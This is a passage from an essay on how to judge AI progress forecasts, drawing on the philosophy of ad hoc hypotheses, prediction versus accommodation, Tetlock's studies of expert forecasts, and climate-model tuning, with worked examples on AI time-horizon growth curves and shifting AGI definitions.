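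The objectors were right in 2022. A picture of a robot does not meet a condition that calls for a woman, even if it seems likely that the model could have drawn one. Alexander was probably right that the remaining difficulty was small, but the bet was about what the pictures showed, not what they suggested about the next model. The correct entry for September 2022 was "not yet met", and he could still have won, since the deadline was almost three years away.

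Alexander's clear win in 2025 also doesn't establish his claim that making models larger would fix these mistakes. The bet tested only whether the mistakes would be gone by a certain date, and GPT-4o differed from DALL-E 2 in design as well as size. Someone could lose this bet and still be right that size alone was not enough.

### A form for recording a forecast

The form below works for either camp. Fill in everything down to "Selection" before looking up the outcome.

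- **Claim:** the exact words, with the sentences before and after them, and where they appeared. Give each part of a compound claim its own form, and note which parts depend on one another.
- **Forecaster:** who made the claim, and who else endorsed it at the time.
- **Date made:** the day, and the latest relevant news the forecaster could have seen.
- **Deadline:** the last day on which the event would count. If the forecaster gave none, write "none".
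- **Probability:** the number. If there is only an adjective, copy it and do not convert it.
- **Measure:** the event or quantity, the threshold, the source of the data and the scope, such as one company or the whole world.
- **Judge:** who decides, and what stake they have in the answer.
- **Selection:** how you came across this claim, and which others by the same person you left out.
- **Outcome, with the date you checked:** true, false, partly true (name the condition that failed), not yet due, or impossible to settle as worded.
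- **Later readings:** every reinterpretation, who offered it and when, and the verdict it would give.

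## Telling a refinement from an ad hoc change

When a forecast fails, its author can usually keep the central claim and change something else. Critics often call such a change ad hoc, Latin for "for this". In everyday use the phrase means only that a change was made for a particular purpose, which is not a fault. Le Verrier, for example, proposed a new planet specifically to explain the path of Uranus. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true of a change before "ad hoc" becomes a criticism.

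### What philosophers mean by ad hoc

Popper thought the fault in an ad hoc change was a lack of testability. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he listed four ways to protect a theory from any result: add an auxiliary hypothesis, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist. He accepted an added hypothesis only if it made the theory more testable, so that the theory ruled out more than before. He also allowed changes of definition, but said that they created a new theory, which must be examined afresh. He forbade changing the usage of a word without saying so.

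Popper's example of a bad addition comes from physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects shrink in the direction they move, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that this idea had no testable consequences. But Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, recounts how the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum proved him wrong in 1959. The idea implied that a similar experiment would detect the ether if the apparatus changed speed, and an experiment by Kennedy and Thorndike had found no such effect. Popper conceded the point. Grünbaum later concluded that an ad hoc hypothesis can be testable, and that its fault is that its other predictions are either unconfirmed or already refuted when we judge it.

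Grünbaum also found a problem with the idea that a better theory rules out more. A revised theory normally contradicts the old one instead of adding to it. Before 1846, astronomers' list of seven planets implied that nobody would find an eighth, which is as testable as the claim that somebody would. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, responds that we should count correct predictions, excluding the data used to make the revision. His example of a revision that only rescues a theory comes from Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that a comet had passed close to the Earth and caused the catastrophes in the Bible. Some cultures that kept good records at the time had recorded no such catastrophes, and Velikovsky attributed collective amnesia only to those cultures.

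Lakatos distinguished three senses of ad hoc in a pair of footnotes to his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave:

- The change predicts nothing new.
- The change makes new predictions, but none of them comes true.
- The change makes new predictions and some come true, but it is an arbitrary patch that doesn't follow from the programme's positive heuristic, its plan for developing the protective belt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a definition of "ad hoc" by the philosopher Elie Zahar that counts an untested prediction as unconfirmed. Under that definition, every revision is ad hoc until somebody tests it.

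Jarrett Leplin blamed the theory more than the change. On his account, an ad hoc change has no support and hides deep problems in a theory that needs rebuilding. A change can therefore be ad hoc only if the theory has other, connected problems. Schindler objects that a theory with only one problem could then never receive an ad hoc repair.

On Schindler's own coherence account, a change made to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Newton's laws gave a good reason to expect an unseen planet near Uranus, and Schindler finds no evidence that astronomers at the time thought the proposal ad hoc. He also argues that a successful prediction doesn't make an assumption any less arbitrary. Physicists who had called the Higgs mechanism (which gives particles their mass) ad hoc didn't withdraw their criticisms when experimenters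 found the Higgs boson, because the discovery didn't explain the mechanism's arbitrary features.

An ad hoc claim can still be true. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year, but nobody in Copernicus's time could see this. Copernicus said that the stars were much farther away than people thought. Nothing in the accepted science of the day supported this, so Schindler counts it as ad hoc, but Copernicus was right. Even so, *On Not Counting the Cost* (2014) explains in terms of probability why a theory becomes less likely if it can survive only with the help of an assumption that was unlikely even if the theory were true. A forecaster may make such an assumption, but should then be less confident in the central claim.

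### One revision, several verdicts

Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2023 that by the end of 2025 AI agents will complete 80% of a fixed set of month-long software projects. She argues that more training computation will be enough, without fixes for particular weaknesses. At the deadline the best agent completes 45%. She attributes the shortfall to agents losing track of decisions they made weeks earlier, and moves the date to 2028. She also predicts that the same agent will complete at least 65% if it receives well-organised notes on its earlier decisions.

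Suppose also that other researchers had already shown that models overlook details in very long inputs, and that none of her other forecasts has failed. Somebody then runs the trial with notes, and the agent completes 48%.

| Account | A change is ad hoc if | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | It doesn't make the claim more testable | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
| Lakatos, on new predictions | It predicts nothing new | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
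| Lakatos, on confirmation | None of its new predictions comes true | Too early to say | Ad hoc |
| Lakatos, on the heuristic | It doesn't fit the programme's own plan | Ad hoc | Ad hoc |
| Grünbaum | Its other predictions are unconfirmed or false | Ad hoc | Ad hoc |
| Leplin | It covers a deeper fault that shows up in other failures | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
| Schindler | Neither the theory nor background knowledge gives a reason for it | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |

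Her explanation fails the test of fit with the heuristic because she had said no special remedies would be needed. If she had written in 2023 that memory was the most likely obstacle, her explanation would have passed.

The verdicts differ because the criteria serve different purposes. Her explanation deserved a test by Popper's and Schindler's criteria, but it has earned no credit by Grünbaum's or by Lakatos's second sense of "ad hoc". Like Vulcan, it was a reasonable proposal that turned out to be wrong. The working rule is to call a revision ad hoc only if it has neither independent support nor new testable consequences. Hers is not ad hoc by this rule, but that only means it could not be dismissed without a test. After the trial she has no good argument for 2028, and her original miss counts fully against her.

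### Six ways to revise a forecast

AI forecasters revise their claims in at least six ways, and each can be legitimate or a rescue.

| Revision | Legitimate when | A rescue when |
|---|---|---|
| Moved date | The forecaster says which assumption was wrong and how correcting it leads to the new date | The date moves and nothing else does |
| Changed parameter | Data collected for another purpose support the new value, and the forecaster accepts everything else it implies | The forecaster tries values until the model gives the desired answer |
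| Added condition | Anyone can check whether the condition held, and it belongs to the mechanism the forecaster described | It appears only after the miss, and nobody can check it |
| Redefined target | The new definition is more exact, and the forecaster still grades the old forecast by the old one | The new definition turns the miss into a hit, or a rival's hit into a miss |
| Reclassified success | The original wording was ambiguous, and the forecaster would have accepted the same reading of an unwelcome result | A narrower claim, made after the deadline, replaces the one that failed |
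| Replaced measure | There is evidence that the old measure didn't track the ability, and the forecaster also gives up past successes that relied on it | The forecaster trusted the measure until it gave an unwelcome result |

Most legitimate refinements commit the forecaster to claims beyond the failure they explain. Suppose a forecaster blames a chip shortage for slower progress than predicted. Companies with plenty of chips should then have progressed faster than companies without them, and a critic can check whether they did. Similarly, a forecaster who lowers the estimated rate of algorithmic progress to explain one miss also changes every other forecast that uses that rate, including any that had been coming true.

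Skeptics face the same demand. If a model passes a test that a skeptic predicted it would fail, the skeptic may say that the questions leaked into its training data. This replaces the original measure with performance on new questions of the same kind, where the model should do much worse. The revision is good when the skeptic predicts that drop and accepts the result if it doesn't happen, but not when the skeptic blames a leak without making any further prediction.

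Several small revisions can also combine to save a forecast from failure, even if no single one would have been enough. A forecaster might move the date by a year, then drop physical tasks from the target, then count success at one company as sufficient. Each change might look modest next to the previous version, so the comparison should always include the original forecast.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

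The best evidence about how people treat their own failed forecasts comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions for almost twenty years from 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic trends for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a summary by Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, on a scale from 0 to 10.

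Tetlock also measured how much experts learned from being wrong. Before the event, he asked each expert how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, how likely it was if the main rival view was right, and how confident they were in their own view. From these answers, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives how much each expert should change their mind.

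Imagine an expert who is 80% confident in a theory on which a regime has only a 10% chance of collapsing. The rival theory puts the chance at 50%. If the regime collapses, confidence in the expert's theory should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 44%

That is a drop of about 36 percentage points. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarises the book, reports that after a failed forecast foxes shifted their views by 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%. The imaginary expert would therefore end up about 59% confident if they were a typical fox and about 73% if they were a typical hedgehog.

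Experts had a set of defences that helped them to stay put. In 1988, for example, Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* reports that, overall, experts who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. Those who had been wrong often said they were almost right, since the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved communism. Most of the defences correspond to a kind of revision found in AI forecasting:

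- **"Off on timing"** moves the date.
- **"Almost right"** reclassifies a miss as something close to a success.
- **"Something unforeseeable got in the way"** adds a condition.
- **"It was the right mistake to make"**, which the Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007) quotes from a talk by Tetlock, replaces the measure. It judges the forecast by whether the error was prudent instead of whether the forecast was accurate. People who warned too early about dangerous AI could say this, and it would be fair if they had said in advance that they were describing a risk worth preparing for.

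Two more defences leave the forecast unchanged. An expert can blame bad luck, but this is less plausible the higher the probability they gave. An expert can also say that nobody can predict politics, but that is hard to reconcile with having been 80% certain.

None of the defences Tetlock described closely matches changing a parameter or redefining a target. He asked experts for judgements rather than model outputs, and he fixed the possible outcomes in advance. People who forecast AI usually choose their own wording, so they can defend a failed forecast in ways his experts could not.

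Any particular defence may still be true despite these numbers. Perhaps the coup did come close to saving the Soviet Union. The sign of bias is that experts who had been wrong used this defence, while those who had predicted the collapse rarely said that they were almost wrong. We can check AI forecasters in the same way. Someone who blames a late forecast on bad luck with chips should be just as ready to credit an early success to good luck with them.

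### Elon Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has repeatedly predicted that AI will outdo any human within about a year or two:

- In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year.
- In June 2025 he told an audience at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would arrive the next year for sure. He defined it as AI smarter than any human at anything.
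- In January 2026 he said in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be no later than 2027.

The 2024 prediction failed by Musk's own account, since in January 2026 he still placed the event in the future. His later predictions are not yet due. In the 22 months between his first and last statements, his outer deadline moved 24 months later, so his forecast put the event no closer at the end than at the start. If a forecaster's estimates are converging on the right date, they should usually slip by less than the time that has passed.

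Rapid progress over those months is some defence of Musk's forecasts, and a forecast that is a year or two out can still be much better than one that is decades out. But "off on timing" needs a reason, and none of the three statements identifies a wrong assumption. The philosophy paper *Magic of ad hoc solutions* calls a solution ad hoc if it lacks a supporting explanation or doesn't diagnose the problem. Musk's new dates fit that description. He could fix this by saying what held AI back in 2025 and what else we should see if he is right.

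He would also need a measure, because under the 2024 wording a supporter could point to any hard task that AI does better than every expert, while a critic could name any job that some human still does better. The June 2025 wording favours the critic because it requires AI to be the best at everything.

### Whether shifting definitions of AGI mark a degenerating programme

Musk moved the date and kept roughly the same target, but other people have been accused of changing the target. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, but no definition is generally accepted. In 2026 Longmire, an independent researcher, argued in a post for the forum LessWrong that this lack of agreement is a symptom of a degenerating programme. LessWrong rejected the post under its rules on AI-assisted writing, but Longmire applies Lakatos directly, and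 the argument deserves an answer.

Longmire divides the history into four stages:

- Before 2020, AGI meant human-level intelligence across cognitive domains, and the benchmark was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.
- From 2020 to 2023, language models passed informal versions of the test but could not reason or plan. Researchers at Google DeepMind then proposed "Levels of AGI" based on capabilities. Longmire accepts this change as legitimate because it predicted steady improvement on benchmarks.
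- In 2024, company projects that used AI mostly failed and models scored badly on new puzzles. OpenAI, Longmire says, redefined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- In 2025 and 2026, a group of academics argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, leaving autonomy and understanding out of the definition. The investment firm Sequoia defined it as "the ability to figure things out", and Amodei called it a marketing term.

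Longmire concludes that supporters answered each failure by shrinking the definition instead of predicting what would come next.

The chronology is seriously wrong, because OpenAI published its definition in its 2018 charter and so can't have adopted it to cover disappointments in 2024. Other evidence is out of date. Longmire cites scores of about 1% on ARC-AGI-2, the second of Chollet's puzzle tests, but gus1365199 reports that leading models approached human level on it within about a year.

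The larger problem is that the four stages don't belong to one programme. A laboratory, a company, a group of academics and an investor each offered a definition, while Amodei dismissed the term without redefining it. Longmire doesn't show that any of the four had earlier forecast AGI under a stricter definition.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains the confusion differently. In an essay that gus1365199 quotes, she says that "AGI" was a useful term around 2006 because it indicated a direction away from the narrow systems of the time, such as spam filters. A rough direction was enough while the target was far away. The best systems are now "inside the fuzzy conceptual cloud", past some people's definitions and well short of others', so the term no longer gives a direction.

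Toner's explanation could also be a convenient excuse, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other revision. If she is right, some definitions should get stricter and others looser as AI improves, including among people with no failed forecast to protect. If Longmire is right, definitions should mostly get looser, and the people loosening them should be those whose predicted dates have passed. Musk's definition, which requires superiority at everything, is much stricter than the one in *Nature*, and that difference fits Toner's explanation better. But these are a few well-known examples, and nobody seems to have tracked the definitions of a fair sample of forecasters.

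Her explanation also has some independent support, because the same thing happens to other words. gus1365199 describes a class discussion about whether people can be friends with an AI. One student had close friends they knew only through text, and realised that they had all assumed they would meet if one of them travelled nearby. Nobody had needed to say so until chatbots offered friendship without the possibility of meeting. The student had made no forecast, so the point was not an attempt to defend one.

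Changes in the meaning of "AGI" don't show that the bullish camp is degenerating. Toner's point justifies giving up a vague word or replacing it with a more exact one. But someone who predicted AGI by 2025 in a demanding sense can't use it to claim success in an easier sense. Under Popper's rule, the new definition makes a new forecast, and we still have to grade the original.

Longmire makes a similar complaint about skeptics, who risk dismissing every new ability as "not real intelligence" without saying what would count. A skeptic who sets a harder test after a model passes the old one has also redefined the target. The change is legitimate if the skeptic can explain what the old test missed and will say, before the next model appears, what that model would have to do to pass.

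## Deciding whether a success counts as a new prediction

A revised forecast earns credit when its new predictions come true, but its supporters may also cite successes that were never in doubt. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster publishes a curve of AI progress and notes that it passes close to every result since 2020. If she fitted the curve to those results, the match gives little reason to trust the curve for 2027.

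Philosophers use *accommodation* to mean fitting a theory or forecast to evidence already in hand. They have argued about its value since the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, so a successful prediction showed that the theory was true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientists to give them much weight.

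### From temporal novelty to use-novelty

Popper and Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if the result was unknown when the theorist proposed the theory. This standard, called *temporal novelty*, stops theorists from taking credit for facts they fitted their theories to, and we can check it by comparing dates.

The temporal definition makes the strength of evidence depend on accidents of timing. Astronomers measured Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein published his theory, so under this definition the result doesn't count as new. If they had first measured it in 1920, after he published, it would have counted, even though the theory and the measurement would have been the same. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, calls this kind of consequence absurd and notes that philosophers gave up the temporal definition long ago.

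In 1973 Zahar proposed that a fact is new if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve, so old facts could count. But when he applied the idea to Mercury, he argued instead that Einstein had not used its orbit to build his theory. The philosopher Michael Gardner separated the two ideas in 1982. A theorist may want to explain a fact and still derive the theory from other principles. Under *use-novelty*, evidence is new if the theorist did not use it to build the theory or set its parameters, whether or not anyone already knew it.

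Einstein gets credit for Mercury under use-novelty, but applying this standard requires finding out how the theorist worked. Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions seem irrelevant to whether a theory deserves belief. They are also hard to discover, because people can tailor a theory to a fact without noticing. Gardner proposed asking instead whether the theorist knew the fact, which is easier to establish.

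John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, asked instead whether the theorist *needed* the fact to build the theory. If the theory can be built without it, the fact counts as new even if the theorist knew it. The planets, for example, sometimes seem to reverse direction in the sky. Copernicus's theory implies this without any adjustment, because we watch from a moving Earth that periodically passes other planets. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to fit. The reversals therefore support Copernicus's theory much more strongly, although astronomers had known about them for centuries. We can judge this by comparing the theories, without knowing what the astronomers were thinking.

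Barnes focuses on why someone endorsed a theory rather than how someone built it. He counts a result as new for a person if that person's published confidence in the theory did not rest on having observed the result. This criterion suits forecasting because forecasters often assign probabilities to models that other people built.

### Worrall's rule on a growth curve

Worrall starts from the fact that the core of a theory usually leaves some numbers open, called its *free parameters*. The wave theory of light, for instance, doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the stripes that the light makes after passing through two slits. The stripes strongly support the calculated wavelength, given that light is a wave, but they are no evidence that light is a wave. Once physicists have the wavelength, the theory also implies what they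 will see with a single slit. They have nothing left to adjust, so a correct result also supports the core claim that light is a wave.

By Worrall's rule, evidence used to set a theory's free parameter supports the fitted version of the theory, assuming its core is true, but does not support the core.

Suppose the core of a forecaster's programme is that the time horizon of AI systems doubles at a steady rate. Her two free parameters are the starting level and the doubling time. She has five measurements, taken six months apart: 4, 8, 32, 64 and 256 minutes. These are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 doublings from one minute. The best straight line through these counts rises by 1.5 doublings every six months, which gives a doubling time of four months.

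By Worrall's rule, the five measurements support a doubling time of four months over one of, say, seven months if growth is steady, but they don't show that it is. The line implies 9.3 doublings, or about 630 minutes, for the sixth measurement. The result is 512 minutes, or 9 doublings. She had no parameter left to adjust, so the near match supports both the four-month figure and her belief in steady growth.

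The rule needs care even in this simple case. Any two of the points are enough to determine a straight line, so the other three could easily have fallen far from it. Worrall would treat as used only as much of the data as the forecaster needed to set the parameters, and would let the rest support her core.

A rival instead fits a fourth-degree polynomial, a curve with five adjustable numbers. It passes exactly through all five points, but it would have done so wherever they fell. For the sixth measurement it gives 17 doublings, or about 91 days. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, discuss a refinement by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, which says that data cannot support a core that would have fitted any other data equally well. The five points therefore give some support to steady growth but none to the polynomial.

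The sixth measurement supports steady growth, but not any particular explanation of it. If the forecaster's hard core is that more computation produces more capability, the measurement supports that claim only to the extent that the claim implies a steady rate.

### Why prediction might deserve extra credit

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) uses a coin example to defend prediction. One person watches 99 tosses of a fair coin, writes down the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The lists are identical and fit the same evidence, yet most of us would trust only the second person about the hundredth toss.

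Maher explains that the second person has shown evidence of a reliable method, while the first has shown only an ability to copy. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if we had initially thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the second person had a reliable method, we should now be nearly certain of it.

This suggests looking at a forecaster's record as well as the argument for the latest forecast. But we also need to know how many people were guessing. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) recounts Barnes's reply that in a large enough community of coin-guessers, the successful one looks like a lottery winner. If 1,000 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions about AI, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right.

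Marc Lange changed the story so that the tosses alternated between heads and tails. In this version we trust the person who watched almost as much as the one who predicted, because the pattern is obvious. Lange concluded that we trusted them differently in the original story because we suspect that a random-looking list has nothing tying its items together. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), argues that his account explains both versions and that it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first.

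#### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Real measurements contain errors, and a curve that follows every error, as the fourth-degree polynomial did, will predict badly.

They draw on a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data:

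score = log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k

The first term is the natural logarithm of the probability of the data given the best-fitting curve of that type, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Higher scores are better. Each extra parameter lowers the score by one, so it is worth adding only if it raises the first term by more than one.

Suppose the errors in the five time-horizon measurements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. Then, apart from a constant shared by every curve, the first term is minus the sum of the squared misses divided by 0.18 (2 × 0.3²).

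| Type of curve | k | Sum of squared misses | Fit term | Score | Doublings implied for the sixth point (actual: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | 22.8 | −126.7 | −127.7 | 4.8 |
| Steady doubling | 2 | 0.3 | −1.7 | −3.7 | 9.3 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 | 17 |

Steady doubling scores better even without the sixth measurement. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that when we can compare scores like these, it makes no further difference who predicted the data and who accommodated them. But when we can't see how somebody built a theory, a successful prediction is evidence that they did not overfit.

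The formula depends on assumptions that it doesn't test. If the forecaster had believed her measurements were three times as precise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the steady line would have scored −17 and the polynomial would have scored better. The sixth measurement would then have revealed the mistake. Douglas and Magnus argue more generally that successful predictions help show whether somebody has applied the formula properly. The formula also assumes that new data come from the same process as the old, so it can't show that a trend is about to break.

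Counting parameters is not always a good guide either. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits noisy training data exactly and still performs well on new data. We find out whether overfitting is benign by testing the model on data that wasn't used to train it.

#### Fudging and severe tests

Peter Lipton was concerned that theorists would fudge, or distort a theory to fit an awkward fact. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning substances gave off phlogiston. When experiments showed that some substances gain weight as they burn, a few supporters suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. That adjustment is obviously contrived, but people often judge their own adjustments too kindly, and outsiders may not notice them. New predictions guard against fudging because a theorist cannot adjust a theory to fit a result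 that nobody has yet obtained. This safeguard matters for forecasts with dozens of assumptions, because readers can seldom tell whether the forecaster chose each value on its merits or because it gave the right total.

Deborah Mayo thinks that prediction matters only because it often goes with a *severe test*, one that a claim would very probably fail if it were false. A claim can also pass a severe test without predicting anything new. For example, a teacher who calculates the average of a class's exam scores builds a claim entirely from the data, but the claim could hardly have fitted those scores if it were false.

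Other ways of using data make a test weak. Mayo discusses a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. If researchers run 20 independent checks on unrelated pairs at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one pair will appear connected. A forecaster who searches dozens of benchmarks and reports only the one with the neatest trend has the same problem, because at least one benchmark might well show a neat trend by chance.

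### The case against extra credit

Colin Howson argued that data used to build a theory can also support it. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 300 are black. We conclude that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws support this conclusion very well, even though we used them to reach it.

He offered another explanation of why prediction looks better. Suppose we consider two cores equally likely. The first implies a certain result outright. The second has a parameter with ten equally plausible values, only one of which implies the result. Before the experiment, the first core has a probability of 50% and each version of the second has 5%. If the result occurs, the first rises to 91% and the surviving version of the second to 9%. The first core predicted the result and the second accommodated it, but the gap between them comes entirely from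 their starting probabilities. John Maynard Keynes had made the related point in 1921 that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason provides the extra support.

The philosopher Robin Collins argued that confidence in a theory should depend on how it is structured and how it relates to the evidence. If we already know these, learning that the theorist predicted the data should not make us more confident.

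Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, accepts that accommodation has real dangers but argues that prediction has problems too, and that its advantage mostly disappears once we count both. Where some advantage remains, more accommodated evidence can often outweigh it. This seems right for growth curves, since a steady line that stays close to fifty measurements is better supported than one that fits five and predicts a sixth. Syrjänen adds that when many competing theorists make many attempts over a long time, some will predict correctly whether or not their theories are true. AI forecasting has the same weakness, because we tend to hear about the people who were right.

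There may even be a case for preferring accommodation. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theorist accommodated them than if the theorist predicted them. Suppose an AI company predicts its next model's score and then runs the test itself. The prediction gives it an extra reason to choose settings that favour the predicted score. An independent tester would remove most of this worry.

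### How Douglas and Magnus reconcile the two sides

Douglas and Magnus accept that prediction has no special power, but they deny that any single virtue, such as simplicity or severity, can replace it. A successful prediction can show that a theorist didn't overfit, that an explanation applies to new facts, or that a whole approach tends to produce good theories. It can also bring in evidence that nobody would otherwise have looked for. They call their view *pluralist instrumental predictivism*.

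They reply to Collins that scientists are never in the position he describes. While a theory is still developing, nobody fully understands its structure, and experts disagree about how simple or explanatory it is. Experts can much more easily agree that somebody predicted something and was right.

They also think a prediction is worth more when it comes from an explanation. Bode's law, an old formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, fitted the known planets and then gave roughly correct distances for Uranus and the asteroid belt. But it had no known mechanism behind it, and it put the next planet, Neptune, at about 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when the actual figure is 30. An AI trend that nobody can explain deserves similar caution, even after a couple of successes.

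By contrast, argon had no place in Mendeleev's periodic table when chemists discovered it, so they added a column for it. That was accommodation, and it could easily have been an ad hoc rescue. But the new column soon led to successful predictions of neon and similar gases, so Douglas and Magnus consider the change legitimate.

The value of a prediction therefore depends on what else we can inspect. If a forecaster publishes her data, her code and the versions she rejected, we can look for overfitting directly. If we have only an essay or an interview, a dated prediction may be our best protection against it.

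### Tuned climate models

Climate scientists have had the same argument about much more detailed models. Some quantities in a climate model are very uncertain, such as how strongly small particles from human activity cool the Earth. Modellers often *tune* such a quantity by choosing the value that best matches past temperatures. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) quote climate scientists who hold that a model's match with the data used to tune it can't increase confidence in the model.

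Steele and Werndl disagree. In the Bayesian approach, a model with a free parameter is a family of versions, one for each setting. The probability of the evidence E on the whole family M is an average over its versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand:

Pr(E | M) = Pr(E | M₁) × Pr(M₁ | M) + Pr(E | M₂) × Pr(M₂ | M) + …

Suppose two rival families of models each have four equally plausible settings. Under the first family's settings, the recorded temperatures have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.2. Under the second family's settings, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.05. We can use the record to find which settings fit best in each family. The record is also four times as probable under the first family as under the second, so it supports the first. The same data therefore both calibrate the models and help us choose between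 them. A flexible model gets no unfair advantage, because settings that fit badly lower its average.

Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in real climate research. In 2002, Harvey and Kaufmann compared climate models that included only human influences with models that also included natural ones. They used past temperatures to narrow the cooling effect of the particles to the weaker half of the range they had considered. The same temperatures favoured the models with both kinds of influence, and all of the best-performing versions were of this type.

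Counting the same support twice would still be a mistake. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who suspects a visitor because of an earring found at the scene of a murder. Considering the earring again gives the detective no further reason for suspicion. Similarly, modellers who chose a model because it matched the record have already counted that match.

In their 2016 article, Steele and Werndl show that some statistical methods use all the data for tuning but still favour models that succeed on new data. One is *cross-validation*, in which a modeller leaves out one measurement, fits the curve to the rest and checks how far the curve is from the omitted one, then repeats this for every measurement. With the five time-horizon measurements, the steady line misses by an average of 0.42 doublings and a third-degree polynomial by 2.1. The modeller then fits the final line to all five points.

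Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, defends a limited preference for prediction. He argues that a climate model can have good features that are very hard to detect directly, and that a successful prediction can be evidence of them. This is compatible with the Bayesian calculation. Steele and Werndl describe what the data support when we can list the possible settings and judge how plausible each one was, and Frisch's argument covers cases where we can't.

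The credit a match deserves also depends on how closely the model was tuned to the data. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, disputed the claim that nearly every model had been calibrated "precisely" to twentieth-century records. In one large set of models, simulated warming over the century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C, much too wide a spread if all the models had been tuned closely to the observed trend. When tuning is that loose, a good match deserves some credit because the model could easily have missed.

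We can use the same data to calibrate a model and to confirm it, as long as we account for how easily the model could have fitted different data. This also applies to forecasters who refit an AI timeline to newly released systems. But a good fit to the past, with or without tuning, supports a forecast only if the future works in a similar way. Some climate scientists doubt that past records tell us much about a climate that nobody has experienced, and Steele and Werndl point out that holding back some of the past data for testing doesn't solve this problem.

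### Questions to ask of any forecast

**Did the forecaster know the result?** If not, a success is new by every definition above, though we should still ask how many other predictions the forecaster made. Alexander's bet on pictures passes because he made it three years before GPT-4o drew the scenes. But he couldn't also count the earlier improvements in GPT that led him to make the forecast as successes.

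**Did the forecaster use the result?** The forecaster may have used it to set a parameter or to choose which trend to extend. If so, the result supports the fitted version, but it supports the core only to the extent that the core could not have fitted other results equally well. When we can't tell, Douglas and Magnus recommend assuming that the forecaster accommodated the result and giving it the credit that accommodation deserves.

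**Would the forecaster have changed the forecast if the result had gone the other way?** A forecaster can use a result without leaving any trace of it in the final model. Suppose she builds three models without using the latest benchmark score, then publishes the only one that agrees with it. She set no parameter from the score, but a different score would have led her to publish a different model, so the agreement is not a new prediction. If a draft written before the score came out contains the same forecast, that is good evidence that the score made no difference.

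These questions apply to skeptics too. If a skeptic bases a theory on the mistakes that language models make today, those mistakes don't count as successful predictions of the theory. The skeptic could earn credit for a new prediction by using the theory to predict a kind of mistake that nobody has tested for yet, and publishing that prediction before the next model comes out.

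## Weighing a success by what the rival camp expected

A correct prediction, even one that is new by every definition, favours one camp only if the other camp thought it less likely. If a bullish forecaster and a skeptic both predict that models will get better at programming next year, and the models do, both were right and the success doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Bayes's rule in odds form

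The *likelihood ratio* measures this difference. It is the probability of the evidence on one view divided by its probability on the rival view. With odds instead of percentages, Bayes's rule becomes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

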